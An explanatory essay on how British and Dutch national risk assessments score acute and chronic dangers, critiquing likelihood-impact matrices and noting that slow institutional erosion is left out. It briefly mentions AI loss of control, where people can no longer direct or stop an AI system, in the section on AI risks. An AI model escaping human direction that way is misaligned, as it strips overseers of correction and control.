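# How intelligence agencies and national risk assessments weigh immediate harms against slow erosion, and what this means for AI

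## Who ranks national threats, and what counts as a slow one?

A national risk assessment is a government's comparison of the dangers that could seriously disrupt a country, from floods and pandemics to terrorism and war. Officials and outside experts describe each danger, estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and give the results to the people who write security strategies and emergency plans. The United Kingdom and the Netherlands both published new editions of their assessments in 2026. Intelligence agencies also judge dangers, though their job is different. Their methods and those of national risk assessments suit sudden dangers much better than harms that build up over years, such as the weakening of a country's courts. Artificial intelligence (AI) can do either kind of harm.

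### Agencies and assessors

The Belfer Center's *Intelligence Basics*, a memo for US lawmakers from a research centre at Harvard, defines intelligence as information that agencies collect, analyse and distribute in response to leaders' questions. *How the IC Works*, a public introduction to the 18 organisations of the US intelligence community, describes their routine. The president and other policymakers set priorities, which steer collection, from satellite images to conversations with human sources. Analysts then judge what the material means for the United States and, where they see cause, warn about developments abroad. Finished reports go to the policymakers, whose follow-up questions can start the next round. Analysts who notice a gap can ask for more collection, but a subject that no policymaker cares about starts with low priority.

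Assessing intelligence is a separate skill from collecting it. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for the prime minister and the National Security Council, compares analysis to fitting together the pieces of a jigsaw. Assessment means understanding the overall picture while some pieces are still missing, and explaining why it matters.

Much of this work concerns foreign governments and groups, but the Dutch civilian service, the AIVD, also investigates at home. It tries to spot threats before they become apparent. The AIVD, which is not a police service, then advises policymakers and local officials and leaves the response mainly to them. Its legal duties, listed in its *Tasks and areas of interest*, include drawing up risk and threat analyses, which overlaps somewhat with the work of the risk assessors.

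Risk assessors consider a wider range of threats. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, describes national security as covering everything from flooding to terrorist attacks and from flu pandemics to cyber incidents, whether or not anybody intends the harm. The hard part is presenting such different risks so that a minister can compare them.

In the Netherlands, intelligence services and risk analysts produce the national risk assessment together. The government commissions it from the National Network of Safety and Security Analysts (ANV). According to RIVM, the public health and environment institute, the ANV is a network rather than a single institute because national security covers so many disciplines. The ANV's *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* (2022) lists its permanent core members: RIVM, which also houses the secretariat; the applied research organisation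 TNO; Clingendael, an institute for international relations; the economics bureau SEO; the research centre WODC; and two intelligence services, the AIVD and its military counterpart, the MIVD. Universities, companies and regional safety authorities supply other experts as the subject requires. All seven core members share responsibility for the quality of the whole assessment, so the intelligence services share responsibility for the flood estimates as well as the scenario about Russian hybrid operations.

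The ANV's newest assessment reached parliament on 16 October 2026. In the covering letter, reproduced in 1848.nl's *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2026* (2026), the government calls the ANV an independent network of experts, though two of its seven core members are government intelligence services. The researchers warn that the risks to Dutch national security have grown considerably since 2022, as Hartholt (2026) reports in *Cyberaanvallen en afhankelijkheid Big Tech bedreigen nationale veiligheid*.

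Britain keeps more of the work inside government. Officials assess the most serious risks in the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), and the National Risk Register (NRR) is its public version. According to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), each risk has one lead department, which owns and scores it. Panels of technical and scientific experts, each under an independent chair, then review the result. The government published the latest register on 14 July 2026, mainly for people who plan for emergencies in businesses, voluntary bodies and public services. It leaves out some highly sensitive matters, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026).

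The lead-department rule makes one department clearly responsible for each danger, which is sensible for floods. It works less well for dangers that don't fit within one department or that a department is helping to cause.

### Some ordinary words with special senses

The Dutch ANV uses "threat" to mean any demonstrable development, event or phenomenon that could harm security or stability, such as terrorism. British officials tend to use the word only for people who mean harm and to call other dangers hazards, so they would usually call a flood a hazard, while the ANV would call it a threat.

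A risk combines the likelihood of a threat with its impact, meaning its overall consequences. British assessors, for example, estimate a 5–25% chance of a pandemic from an unknown pathogen within five years and rate its impact as catastrophic. The period over which they judge a threat's likelihood, here five years, is the assessment window. For malicious acts such as cyberattacks, the British window is two years because such threats change faster.

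An acute risk is a possible event with a start and an end that would call for an emergency response. A typical example is the British planning case for a river flood, which describes two weeks of flooding in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. Planners call this a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible version of a danger, excluding highly unlikely extremes.

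A chronic risk is a continuing process that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. One example is antimicrobial resistance, the growing ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them. Chronic risks cause damage themselves and also make emergencies more likely or worse. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, from July 2025, covers 26 such risks and says that antimicrobial resistance worsens the risk of infectious disease outbreaks.

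In 2022, the ANV classed the same problem as a latent threat. Its experts described these threats alongside the scored scenarios but did not score them. The category overlaps with Britain's chronic risks, but a chronic risk is already doing gradual damage, while a latent threat may do little for ten or twenty years. Latent threats often have a tipping point after which repair becomes very difficult, and people frequently recognise it only in retrospect.

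Institutional erosion is the gradual loss of the ability of courts, parliaments, elections, public administration or the press to do their work. For example, a parliament might receive its bills a little later each year until members are voting on texts they have had no time to read, even though no single late bill matters much. The ANV's experts can assess harm of this type when they rate damage to the democratic constitutional system. They consider political representation, public administration, public order, an independent judiciary and constitutional rights, and their rating rises with the number of elements affected and the time the damage lasts.

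### Three tools

A likelihood-impact matrix is a grid on which assessors place each danger by how probable it is and how much harm it would do. The most worrying dangers are in the corner where both are high.

Warning intelligence is the branch of intelligence that watches for coming dangers and alerts decision-makers in time to act. Analysts choose in advance which signs, or indicators, to watch for, such as field hospitals moving towards a border.

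Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter years from now. The Joint Intelligence Organisation's horizon scanning includes identifying and monitoring countries at risk of instability.

### A week without hospitals, ten years of weaker courts

Suppose attackers lock a country's hospital computers. Surgeons cancel operations, ambulances drive farther, nurses go back to paper records, and some patients die who would otherwise have lived. The systems come back after a week.

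This is a terrible event, but assessors know how to handle it because it has a first day and a last day. Experts can argue about its probability over the next two years and compare its deaths and costs with those of a flood. They also have reason to take it seriously. The Dutch National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security (NCTV), who commissions the ANV's assessment, holds in *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2026* (2026) that a cyber incident severe enough to disrupt society is a matter of when, not whether. Monterie (2026) reports in *Cyberaanval op cloudprovider grootste digitale veiligheidsrisico voor Nederland* that the ANV's new assessment puts an attack on a cloud provider among the most likely scenarios with potentially large consequences. The experts know what they are estimating, though their estimates may still be poor, and the ANV conceded in 2022 that experts cannot always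 determine what effects a cyber threat would have.

Suppose the independence of a country's courts declines over ten years. The government leaves judicial vacancies open, then gives a minister more say over who fills them. The courts' budget falls behind inflation. A ministry transfers a judge who ruled against the state to a distant town. Officials comply late with one judgment and ignore another. The government can defend each step, and some of its defences are good. By the end, a citizen with a strong case against the state no longer expects to win, though nobody could identify the day that changed.

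If the experts estimate the chance that the whole decline will run its course within five years, the answer is close to zero, because the decline takes ten. If they estimate the chance of the next small step, such as one more unfilled vacancy, the answer may be close to certain, but that step does almost no harm. Either way, the danger ranks low on the grid. The experts could instead score an imagined crisis, such as a government openly defying its highest court. The British register has a similar new entry on significant disruption to the criminal justice system, which officials added out of concern about sudden strain on essential services. A scenario of that type captures a shock to the courts but leaves out the ten years of decline.

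With courts, unlike hospitals, it is also difficult to decide who should make the judgement. Experts can describe a burst dyke without helping or hurting any political party. The ANV's new assessment includes a scenario called "infiltration of public administration", in which a radical anti-establishment party wins local elections and gains a majority on a handful of municipal councils. Within a month, an opposition member of parliament put questions about it to the justice minister, set out in Van Houwelingen (2026), *De Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2026*. Whatever the scenario's merits, experts who describe a danger that arises through elections become involved in the politics they are assessing. And if the current government is doing the damage, the assessors would have to report it to their own client.

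### What a ranking is for

Governments want a ranking to guide where they spend money, what intelligence they collect, which emergencies they plan for, and what deserves the attention of ministers and the public. A single list is unlikely to do all four, though people often talk as if it could. The ANV's assessment leaves priorities to the National Security Strategy and instead offers several ways to read the grid. For the most damaging threats, it suggests reducing the chance that they happen. For the most likely ones, it suggests checking whether society is prepared.

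A finance ministry deciding where extra money would prevent the most harm can learn little from a threat's high position on the ANV's grid. The answer depends on the defences already in place, which the ANV takes as its starting point and does not evaluate separately. Flooding from the sea, for example, is among the most damaging dangers on the Dutch list, but the country already has long-term protection against it.

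Priorities for intelligence collection differ from threat rankings, because secret information is worth collecting only where it could change a decision. A hostile state's plans for a cyberattack meet that test. A heatwave may rank just as high as a threat, but spies can't help forecast it. The decline of the courts happens largely in the open, through statutes, budgets and appointments, so the shortage is of people who read these records together over many years.

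Planners care most about consequences. The UK Government prepares for effects that many risks share, such as disruption to essential services, regardless of the cause. A team arranging emergency drinking water has little need to know whether sabotage ranks above a burst main. It is hard to see what an emergency plan for a slow decline in judicial independence would contain, because the decline causes no sudden disruption to respond to.

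Attention is the scarcest of the four. A minister needs to know what requires a decision this month, which depends more on a threat's timing than its size. Slow dangers get little attention because they look least urgent early on, when each step is small, though that is often the best time to act.

There is still a good argument for a single list. The British guide defends its standard scoring because it lets planners and businesses compare threats and set priorities. With four lists, every department could point to the one that ranks its own danger first. But the British list compares only acute risks. Officials assess chronic risks separately, using methods for thinking about the future, because they judged probability scoring less effective for lasting, systemic problems. The two assessments connect when the owners of acute risks must show how chronic risks contribute to emergencies and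 make them worse. This leaves no obvious way to compare acute risks with harm that never produces an emergency.

AI poses both sudden and slow dangers. It could help attackers shut down hospitals, and it could help weaken the courts if judges came to rely on systems whose reasoning they could not check. British officials class the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change. The slow harms in their analysis include job losses that shrink the tax base, disinformation that deepens mistrust of government and the media, and more power for a few large technology companies. The same analysis links AI to sudden events, including cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Dutch cybersecurity assessment for 2026 is subtitled "AI accelerates, deepens and broadens the threat". Another danger is loss of control, in which people can no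 longer direct or stop an AI system. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology includes such scenarios in a separate AI risk register, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

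## How does a likelihood-impact matrix produce a ranking?

To place a danger on a likelihood-impact matrix, British and Dutch assessors follow much the same steps. They turn the danger into a scenario, estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and mark the result in one of 25 cells. Their choices at each step can move a danger to another cell even if the danger itself has not changed.

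### From a danger to a scenario

Terrorism as a whole is too broad to be given a probability, but a particular kind of attack is easier to estimate, so assessors begin by writing scenarios. The ANV wrote more than 60 scenarios for its 2022 assessment. Each is a short storyline that analysts assembled from lists of the actors and circumstances relevant to that type of threat. One terrorism scenario has a lone attacker, and another has a large attack on several locations with explosives and firearms. The ANV offers these as illustrations and doesn't try to cover every form terrorism might take.

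British departments choose their risks after consulting officials, scientists and industry. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) describes the goal as a representative range of risks, not a complete list. Departments then write a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk they own. If different versions of a danger would need very different planning, the department writes a separate scenario for each, so tidal, river and surface-water flooding appear as three entries.

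The same danger can occur at different scales, though, and the small versions are usually more common than the large ones. Influenza could be drawn as a curve on the grid, but the ANV marked two points: a flu epidemic, which its experts rated very likely and serious, and a flu pandemic, which they rated somewhat likely and very serious. Only the epidemic is among the nine scenarios that the ANV singles out for combining high likelihood with high impact. The choice of scenario also changed the rating for flooding from the sea. Earlier Dutch assessments used a flood in the Randstad, the urban west of the country, but in 2022 the analysts chose one in Flevoland and part of the north. The impact rating stayed catastrophic, while the likelihood rose by one class.

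The British rule of assessing the worst plausible version of a risk has the advantage of giving every department the same instruction about how severe a scenario to choose. But someone still has to decide what counts as plausible. A department that accepts more extreme scenarios as plausible will assess a more harmful and less likely one than a department with a stricter standard, and so will place the same risk in a different part of the grid.

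### Estimating likelihood

For floods, accidents and disease, British departments estimate the chance of the scenario from data, modelling and expert analysis. Attacks are harder to estimate because an attacker decides whether they happen. For these, officials weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, then convert the judgements into a percentage using the yardstick that British intelligence analysts use to match verbal labels to numbers. In both cases the percentage is the chance that the scenario happens at least once during the assessment window. Dutch experts also estimate a percentage where they can. Otherwise, they choose from a scale of descriptions that runs from scenarios that lack concrete indications and aren't plausible to scenarios that concrete indications suggest could happen.

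| Class | British likelihood | Dutch likelihood | Dutch impact: deaths | Dutch impact: costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | very unlikely: under 0.05% | limited: under 10 | under €50 million |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | unlikely: 0.05–0.5% | substantial: 10–100 | €50–500 million |
| 3 | 1–5% | somewhat likely: 0.5–5% | serious: 100–1,000 | €500 million–5 billion |
| 4 | 5–25% | likely: 5–50% | very serious: 1,000–10,000 | €5–50 billion |
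| 5 | over 25% | very likely: 50–100% | catastrophic: over 10,000 | over €50 billion |

Each step on the British likelihood scale is about five times the one before, and each step on the Dutch scales is about ten times. If the steps were equal in size, almost every scenario would fall into the lowest column. The top British likelihood band starts at only 25% because, according to the Cabinet Office, all the risks in the assessment are relatively unlikely.

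Two competent groups can reach quite different likelihoods for a similar risk, even though the scales look precise. The British assessment puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic within five years at 5–25%. In 2022, the ANV's experts rated a pandemic worse than Covid-19 as somewhat likely, which means 0.5–5% over the same period. The scenarios differ in their details and the publications are four years apart, but the two ranges meet only at 5%, despite the long historical record of pandemics.

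### Two years or five

British assessors judge malicious risks over two years and all others over five, then plot both on the same axis. The two kinds of risk are therefore not quite comparable, although the Cabinet Office says this method allows like-for-like comparison. Suppose a cyberattack has a 3% chance of happening over two years, which puts it in the 1–5% band. Five years is two and a half times as long, so if the rate stays constant, the chance of avoiding an attack for five years is 0.97 to the power of 2.5, or about 0.927. That leaves a 7.3% chance of at least one attack. A flood with the same chance over five years would be in the next band up.

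Many malicious risks would also rise a band if officials assessed them over five years, as they do floods. In the 1–5% band, this applies to every attack with a two-year chance above about 2%. An attack with an 11% chance over two years would reach the top band. The Dutch experts avoid the problem by judging every risk over five years, and on their scale the cyberattack would count as likely.

A two-year window for attacks is still defensible. A group may acquire new tools or lose interest, and AI can already automate the launch of cyberattacks, so few analysts would assume a constant rate of attacks over five years. But a two-year figure isn't comparable with a five-year one. Rather than extend the attack estimates to five years, officials could convert the flood estimates to two. The rate of river flooding changes little within five years, so a flood's 7.3% chance over five years can reasonably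 be restated as 3% over two. Until someone does this, the British grid makes attacks look less likely, relative to accidents and natural hazards, than the officials' own estimates imply.

### Estimating harm

British assessors score each scenario from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour (including public outrage), security (including the effect on the police and the criminal justice system), international order and the environment. The scores reflect the scope, scale and duration of the harm. Assessors focus on harm at home even when the event happens abroad. According to a government paper collected by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), once officials have agreed on a worst case, the department enters the same kinds of figures in a spreadsheet for every risk.

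The Dutch method has 18 criteria, grouped under six national security interests such as physical safety and economic security. Experts rate each criterion from "not applicable" to "catastrophic". The scales for deaths and money rise in proportion, so every boundary between classes implies €5 million per death. The ANV does not present this as the price of a life, but any method that puts deaths and euros on one scale contains an exchange rate, and readers can work this one out. For criteria without natural units, such as damage to the democratic constitutional system, the experts have to use their judgement.

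Assessors then combine the scores, and the rule they use can matter more than any single score. If a danger rates 5 on one of the seven British dimensions and 0 on the other six, its average is 0.7, which is negligible, but its maximum is 5, which is catastrophic. The 2026 guide describes British impact scores as driven by the most severe consequences, which suggests a rule closer to the maximum. The Dutch results also suggest such a rule, since an attack on a cloud provider is rated very serious overall even though it does maximum damage to the integrity of digital infrastructure and barely any other harm. Compared with averaging, this kind of rule gives a higher rating to any danger whose harm is concentrated on one dimension.

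Britain's panels of outside experts only check the departments' scores for inconsistencies and weak assumptions, while the Dutch experts do the scoring themselves. The Dutch scoring meetings took place mostly online in January and February 2022 and ended just before Russia invaded Ukraine. The ANV acknowledged that several scenarios had probably become more likely but left their scores alone, because changing them would have required new expert sessions. British officials now update their classified assessment several times a year.

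### Reading the finished grid

The 2026 British register sorts 95 entries (87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios) into 25 cells, so some entries must tie. A pandemic and the failure of water infrastructure are both in the top corner, with catastrophic impact and a high likelihood. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from a business-continuity institute, describes them as the most severe risks facing the country. Water infrastructure failure first received the highest impact score in this edition, after officials found that an outage would disrupt essential services far more than they had thought.

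The ANV shades its cells by combined likelihood and impact and lists the nine scenarios in the darkest occupied cells. It says that the list isn't a ranking, that readers shouldn't fixate on it, and that it did not multiply likelihood by impact to produce it. The pattern still looks as if it had. Both Dutch scales rise roughly tenfold per class, so moving up one class in likelihood and down one in impact leaves the product about the same. The nine scenarios lie on this diagonal of the matrix. The pandemic is somewhat likely and catastrophic. The hurricane, heat and drought, fossil energy imports and the cloud attack are likely and very serious. Wildfires, the flu epidemic, trade disruption and Russian hybrid operations are very likely and serious.

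That product, a danger's probability multiplied by its size, is its expected harm. A 10% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths both have an expected toll of 100. Expected harm is the natural measure for testing whether a matrix ranks dangers reasonably, though a government could sensibly rank them on another basis and may well fear the 10,000 deaths more.

### Cox's objection

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined the mathematics of these grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can also give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

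On the Dutch scales, two dangers in the same cell can differ a hundredfold in expected harm. If all the harm consists of deaths, the cell for likely and very serious events runs from a 5% chance of 1,000 deaths, an expected toll of 50, to a 50% chance of 10,000, an expected toll of 5,000. The cells one diagonal below it run from 5 to 500, so the ranges overlap between 50 and 500. A reader can be certain which of two dangers has the larger expected toll only when they are at least two diagonals apart.

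Cox's proofs limit how a matrix can be coloured. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains them, starting from the modest requirement that every danger in a red cell be a larger risk than every danger in a green one. This means that no red cell can share an edge with a green cell. Points of equal risk form a downward-sloping curve. Where such a curve crosses a shared edge, part of the green cell lies above it and part of the red cell lies below it, so some dangers in the green cell would be larger than some in the red cell.

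Cox adds two more requirements. A small rise in likelihood and impact should never move a risk straight from green to red, and equal risks should get the same colour as far as a grid allows. On a three-by-three grid with three colours, only one scheme meets all three requirements. The left column and the bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the rest are yellow.

The proof that the left column must be green assumes that harm has a ceiling. The Dutch class for catastrophe has none, since it covers everything above 10,000 deaths. A 0.04% chance of 11,000 deaths has an expected toll of about four. The same chance of a million deaths has an expected toll of 400, and for ten million deaths it is 4,000. All three would go into the same cell of the "very unlikely" column. No single colour suits that cell, and the most extreme dangers end up there.

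Cox's most damaging result for matrices concerns hazards whose frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the more harmful ones tend to be rarer. He writes that matrices can be "worse than useless" for these hazards, leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. This is easy to reproduce with five invented dangers on the Dutch scales.

| Danger | Chance over five years | Deaths | Dutch cell | Shading | Expected deaths |
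|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 120 | very likely, serious | darkest | 72 |
| B | 40% | 900 | likely, serious | lighter | 360 |
| C | 6% | 1,200 | likely, very serious | darkest | 72 |
| D | 4% | 9,000 | somewhat likely, very serious | lighter | 360 |
| E | 0.6% | 12,000 | somewhat likely, catastrophic | darkest | 72 |

The dangers become rarer and deadlier down the list. The shading ranks A, C and E above B and D, although B and D each have five times the expected toll. A reader who trusts the shading would be wrong in all six comparisons between a dark cell and a lighter one, while someone tossing a coin would get three right on average.

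The numbers in this example were chosen to make the matrix perform badly, with A, C and E just inside the lower edges of their cells and B and D near the upper edges of theirs. A matrix would rank randomly scattered dangers more accurately. But the negative correlation between likelihood and impact is realistic. Eight to Late calls it quite common, and national assessments encourage it by leaving out events that are both rare and trivial. The ANV also found nothing to put in the most extreme cells, where a danger would be very likely and at least very serious. The remaining dangers tend to run from frequent and moderate to rare and terrible, the pattern that a matrix ranks least accurately.

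### What the defenders say

Practitioners mostly accept the mathematical criticisms of matrices. Talbot (2018), who works in risk management, grants that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. The case for the matrix is that it gets people to discuss risks, keeps the workshop on track, brings some consistency and shows the result on one page. The discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. In another article, Talbot objects that critics test a poorly defined matrix without the information that real users bring to it. He compares this to a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose, which doesn't reflect how people take the drug.

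This reply partly holds for national assessments. Cox complained that users have to interpret vague categories for themselves, but the British and Dutch scales attach numbers to many of their categories. British officials also record how confident they are in each score, and the 2023 register shows the uncertainty as lines extending from each dot. Anyone with access to the percentages behind the cells can compare two dangers in the same cell directly.

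But the reply is a better defense of the meeting than of the grid. Most people who use a national register did not attend the meeting and see only the grid, which the British guide recommends they use to compare threats. The 2023 register made comparison even harder by grouping some sensitive risks and plotting each group at the average of its risks' scores, a position that might not match any of them.

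*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) returns to one of Cox's examples, based on a US military standard, in which a matrix ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order. It proposes dropping the categories and using numbers throughout, and a tool for this is in development. Using numbers would remove the errors caused by the cells, but it would not correct a wrong probability or add a scenario that nobody wrote down.

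### The pandemic that was missing from the list

Britain was badly prepared for Covid-19 even though its risk matrix had put pandemics at the top. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, national assessments had named pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk from 2005 until the eve of the pandemic. A 2018 briefing for the new health secretary put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and the worst case at 750,000 deaths. At a constant rate, 3% a year is about 14% over five years, a high score on today's British scale.

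The Inquiry traces much of the failure to the choice of scenarios. The two scenarios for human infectious disease were pandemic flu, with up to 820,000 deaths in the 2019 assessment, and a new infectious disease modelled on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, with 200 deaths and 2,000 other casualties. Neither covered a new virus that wasn't influenza but could spread like it. Nobody had scored that possibility, so nobody was responsible for it or planned for it. The Inquiry asked for the national SARS contingency plan mentioned in earlier assessments, but never received it and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

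Some witnesses called Covid-19 a black swan, an event no one could reasonably have foreseen. The Inquiry rejected this, since SARS and a related disease, MERS, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessments from 2016 to 2020, offered a better defence. She argued that no government can plan for everything and that her unit lacked the capacity to develop many pandemic scenarios. The system relied on building general capabilities and adapting them quickly, which is sensible if planners can identify the right capabilities from the scenarios. The flu plans offered little on large-scale contact tracing, which officials had considered only for small outbreaks that needed little of it.

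The Inquiry identified five flaws, the first of which was reliance on a single scenario. Planners also concentrated on coping with a pandemic's effects and gave little thought to stopping its spread. The 2019 worst case left out the effect of any countermeasures, so hundreds of thousands of deaths became a starting assumption. Assessors did not consider how an emergency and the response to it could set off other emergencies. They had never covered the risks of a lockdown, which was part of the reason national output fell by 25% between February and April 2020. They also paid too little attention to long-term problems such as poor public health, and the link between their assessments and actual plans was weak.

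The Inquiry also wanted to give likelihood less weight. It agreed with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which had reviewed the method for the government in 2021, that likelihood is hard to estimate with confidence and shouldn't be the main factor in setting priorities. Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, pointed out that very unlikely events with huge impacts will still have those impacts if they occur. But planners who ignored likelihood altogether would have no reason to prepare for floods rather than asteroids. Giving unlikely events little weight also doesn't explain what went wrong with Covid-19, because officials had rated pandemics as highly likely. Their earlier mistake was using influenza to represent all pandemics.

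A worst-case scenario can mislead people even when it is roughly right. A 2010 review of the swine flu response warned that people might mistake these scenarios for predictions. The former cabinet secretary Mark Sedwill told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that in early 2020 the government thought too much about how likely the worst case was and too little about what was likely to happen, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. The Inquiry's *Module 2 report* called February 2020 "a lost month", although it found that all four UK governments knew that, in the worst case, up to 80% of the population would catch the virus.

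### The government's answer

In its formal reply, the UK government (2025) agreed that planning shouldn't rest on one reasonable worst case alone. It said its guidance already required departments to develop several scenarios, and it promised to make the variations more prominent and state each scenario's assumptions more clearly. It also pointed to its new analysis of linked risks. But it kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for general emergency capabilities, arguing that a challenging but plausible scenario shows what many different emergencies would require. The UK Health Security Agency has gone further on health risks. Its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2025) adapts the national method to cover more health hazards, and the government says the assessment uses several planning assumptions, including cases in which countermeasures work.

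The more radical promise was to test, by 2026, a method that considers how well prepared the country is instead of how likely each risk is. A danger would rank higher if the country couldn't cope with it and lower once it could, even if the danger were just as likely as before. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), a July progress report, says that work on this pilot had begun with the Royal Academy of Engineering and that a wider review of the assessment method would start in late 2025. The guide to the 2026 register still gives each risk a reasonable worst case and plots likelihood on one of the matrix's two axes.

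## Where do national risk assessments put slow institutional erosion?

The gradual weakening of a court system fits badly on a likelihood-impact matrix because it has usually already begun when the assessors meet. Governments can move slow harms into a separate document with its own method, as Britain did in 2023, or keep them on the matrix and adapt the method, as the Dutch did by adding a category for the harms the matrix handles worst. Neither country has found a good way to include the decline of its own institutions.

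### Britain's separate list

The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, which accompanied the 2023 edition, explains that officials left out chronic risks to make the register more usable for emergency planners. This is fair, since a fire chief can do much more with a two-week flood scenario than with an entry on the ageing of the population. Officials promised a new process for chronic risks, and the result appeared about two years later.

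The change came out of a wide review of the method, which was partly influenced by a parliamentary inquiry. In October 2020 the House of Lords appointed a committee to consider how the government assesses and plans for "disruptive national hazards". The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) mainly recommended, as summarised in PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks*, that the government stop trying to forecast separate risks and build general resilience instead. The committee's chair, Lord Arbuthnot, later said in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) that an official had told the committee that other governments saw the British assessment as a gold standard. The UK Government agreed with the spirit of the report and accepted many of its recommendations.

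The review also lengthened the assessment window for accidents and natural hazards from two years to five, because officials thought they could assess such risks with confidence that far ahead. It left the window for malicious risks at two years. How far ahead officials can forecast is a reasonable basis for choosing a window for floods, but it has nothing to do with how long a harm takes to arrive.

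General resilience doesn't help much against institutional erosion either. Stockpiles and trained response teams are useful in any emergency, but a country's resilience also depends heavily on its courts, ministries and local authorities, so it weakens as they decline.

The *Chronic Risks Analysis* followed in July 2025 and was the UK Government's first dedicated assessment of medium- to long-term risks. Officials at the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science consulted people inside and outside government and chose 26 risks in seven themes: security, technology, geopolitics, environment, society, biosecurity and the economy. They reviewed the literature on each risk's current state and asked other officials and academics to challenge their interpretation. To look ahead, they used existing government scenarios and, where there were none, ran workshops to generate ideas. They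 then identified which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another and wrote scenarios combining them.

A finished entry describes a risk's current state, some possible futures and its effects on other systems, without percentages or impact scores. Officials call probability "less effective" for such problems, which is an understatement. For example, the chance that climate change will occur within five years is 100%, and a planner learns nothing from that figure.

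The 26 risks aren't scored, so they have no order. Officials suggest that organisations using the analysis might pick several risks at random, to help a group notice connections it wouldn't have looked for. The group writes short scenarios in which the risks combine, then follows one of them through its consequences after two to three years, three to five years, and five to twenty. In the UK Government's example, AI-designed ransomware makes cyberattacks more frequent and more severe, and firms try to hire more defenders, but too few people have the skills, so many firms stay exposed. Finally, the group chooses its three most important actions.

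This is a good way to find blind spots, but it won't help a finance ministry choose between antimicrobial resistance and plant pests. Each organisation ranks its own actions, and there is no other ranking.

There is a case for not ranking chronic risks. British and Dutch experts gave quite different likelihoods for a severe pandemic, even with centuries of pandemics to go on. They would have far less evidence for the effects of skills shortages over twenty years, yet a score for those effects would look as reliable as the score for a flood. The drawback is that chronic risks may be easier to overlook. The 2026 register comes with a list of the most significant acute risks, which a minister can read in two minutes, but there is no similar list for chronic risks. Officials also revise the classified acute assessment several times a year, whereas they describe the chronic analysis as a snapshot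 and plan the next one before the end of the current Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

### What the British list leaves out

The *Chronic Risks Analysis* has entries for plant pests and foodborne diseases but none for courts, Parliament, elections or the civil service. The closest entries cover challenges to international institutions, threats from hostile states, and disinformation. They contain a good deal about how outsiders and disinformation might damage British institutions, but little about how budgets, appointments or neglect might.

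Pat McFadden, the minister who introduced the analysis, came close to naming the missing entry when he wrote in the foreword that years of underinvestment in public services had undoubtedly made the impact of Covid-19 worse. Such underinvestment meets the document's own definition of a chronic risk.

The method would work well for assessing the decline of the courts. The evidence would be judicial vacancies, budgets after inflation, waiting times and the number of judgments that ministries obeyed late or not at all. A workshop could ask what businesses and tenants will do in ten years if they no longer expect to win a good case against the state. The mapping exercise would probably find links to fraud and public disorder. The omission therefore comes from the choice of risks, which officials made by consultation. The consultation was run from the centre of government, which may be why it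 produced no entry on damage that governments do.

Officials included one awkward subject, end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and the recipient from reading a message. It is on the list of 26 risks with an asterisk and a note that the analysis is under review, so only 25 have an assessment. A similar placeholder for domestic institutions would at least have shown readers that someone had considered them.

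The main register has the same gap because its risk owners have to consider only the chronic risks on the list. The owner of the new criminal justice entry, for example, must consider AI, climate change and global supply chains, but no owner has to consider ten years of unfilled judicial posts.

Even where the link is compulsory, planners may give it little attention. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (November 2026) found that current plans mostly deal with a single emergency and neglect emergencies that happen together or set one another off. If planners are still working out how a power cut leads to a water shortage, they are unlikely to spend much time on how a decade of decline could lead to either.

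### The Dutch keep erosion on the grid

The Dutch method covers this kind of damage under criterion 5.2, damage to the democratic constitutional system, which belongs to the national security interest of social and political stability. The decline of the courts would directly harm one of the system's five elements. It would probably harm a second, since constitutional rights are worth less when nobody can enforce them. The extent of the damage is modest, but its duration is very long, and the criterion, unlike a count of deaths, gives weight to duration. The absence of deaths or flooded land need not lower the overall impact rating, since one high rating seems to be enough to raise it.

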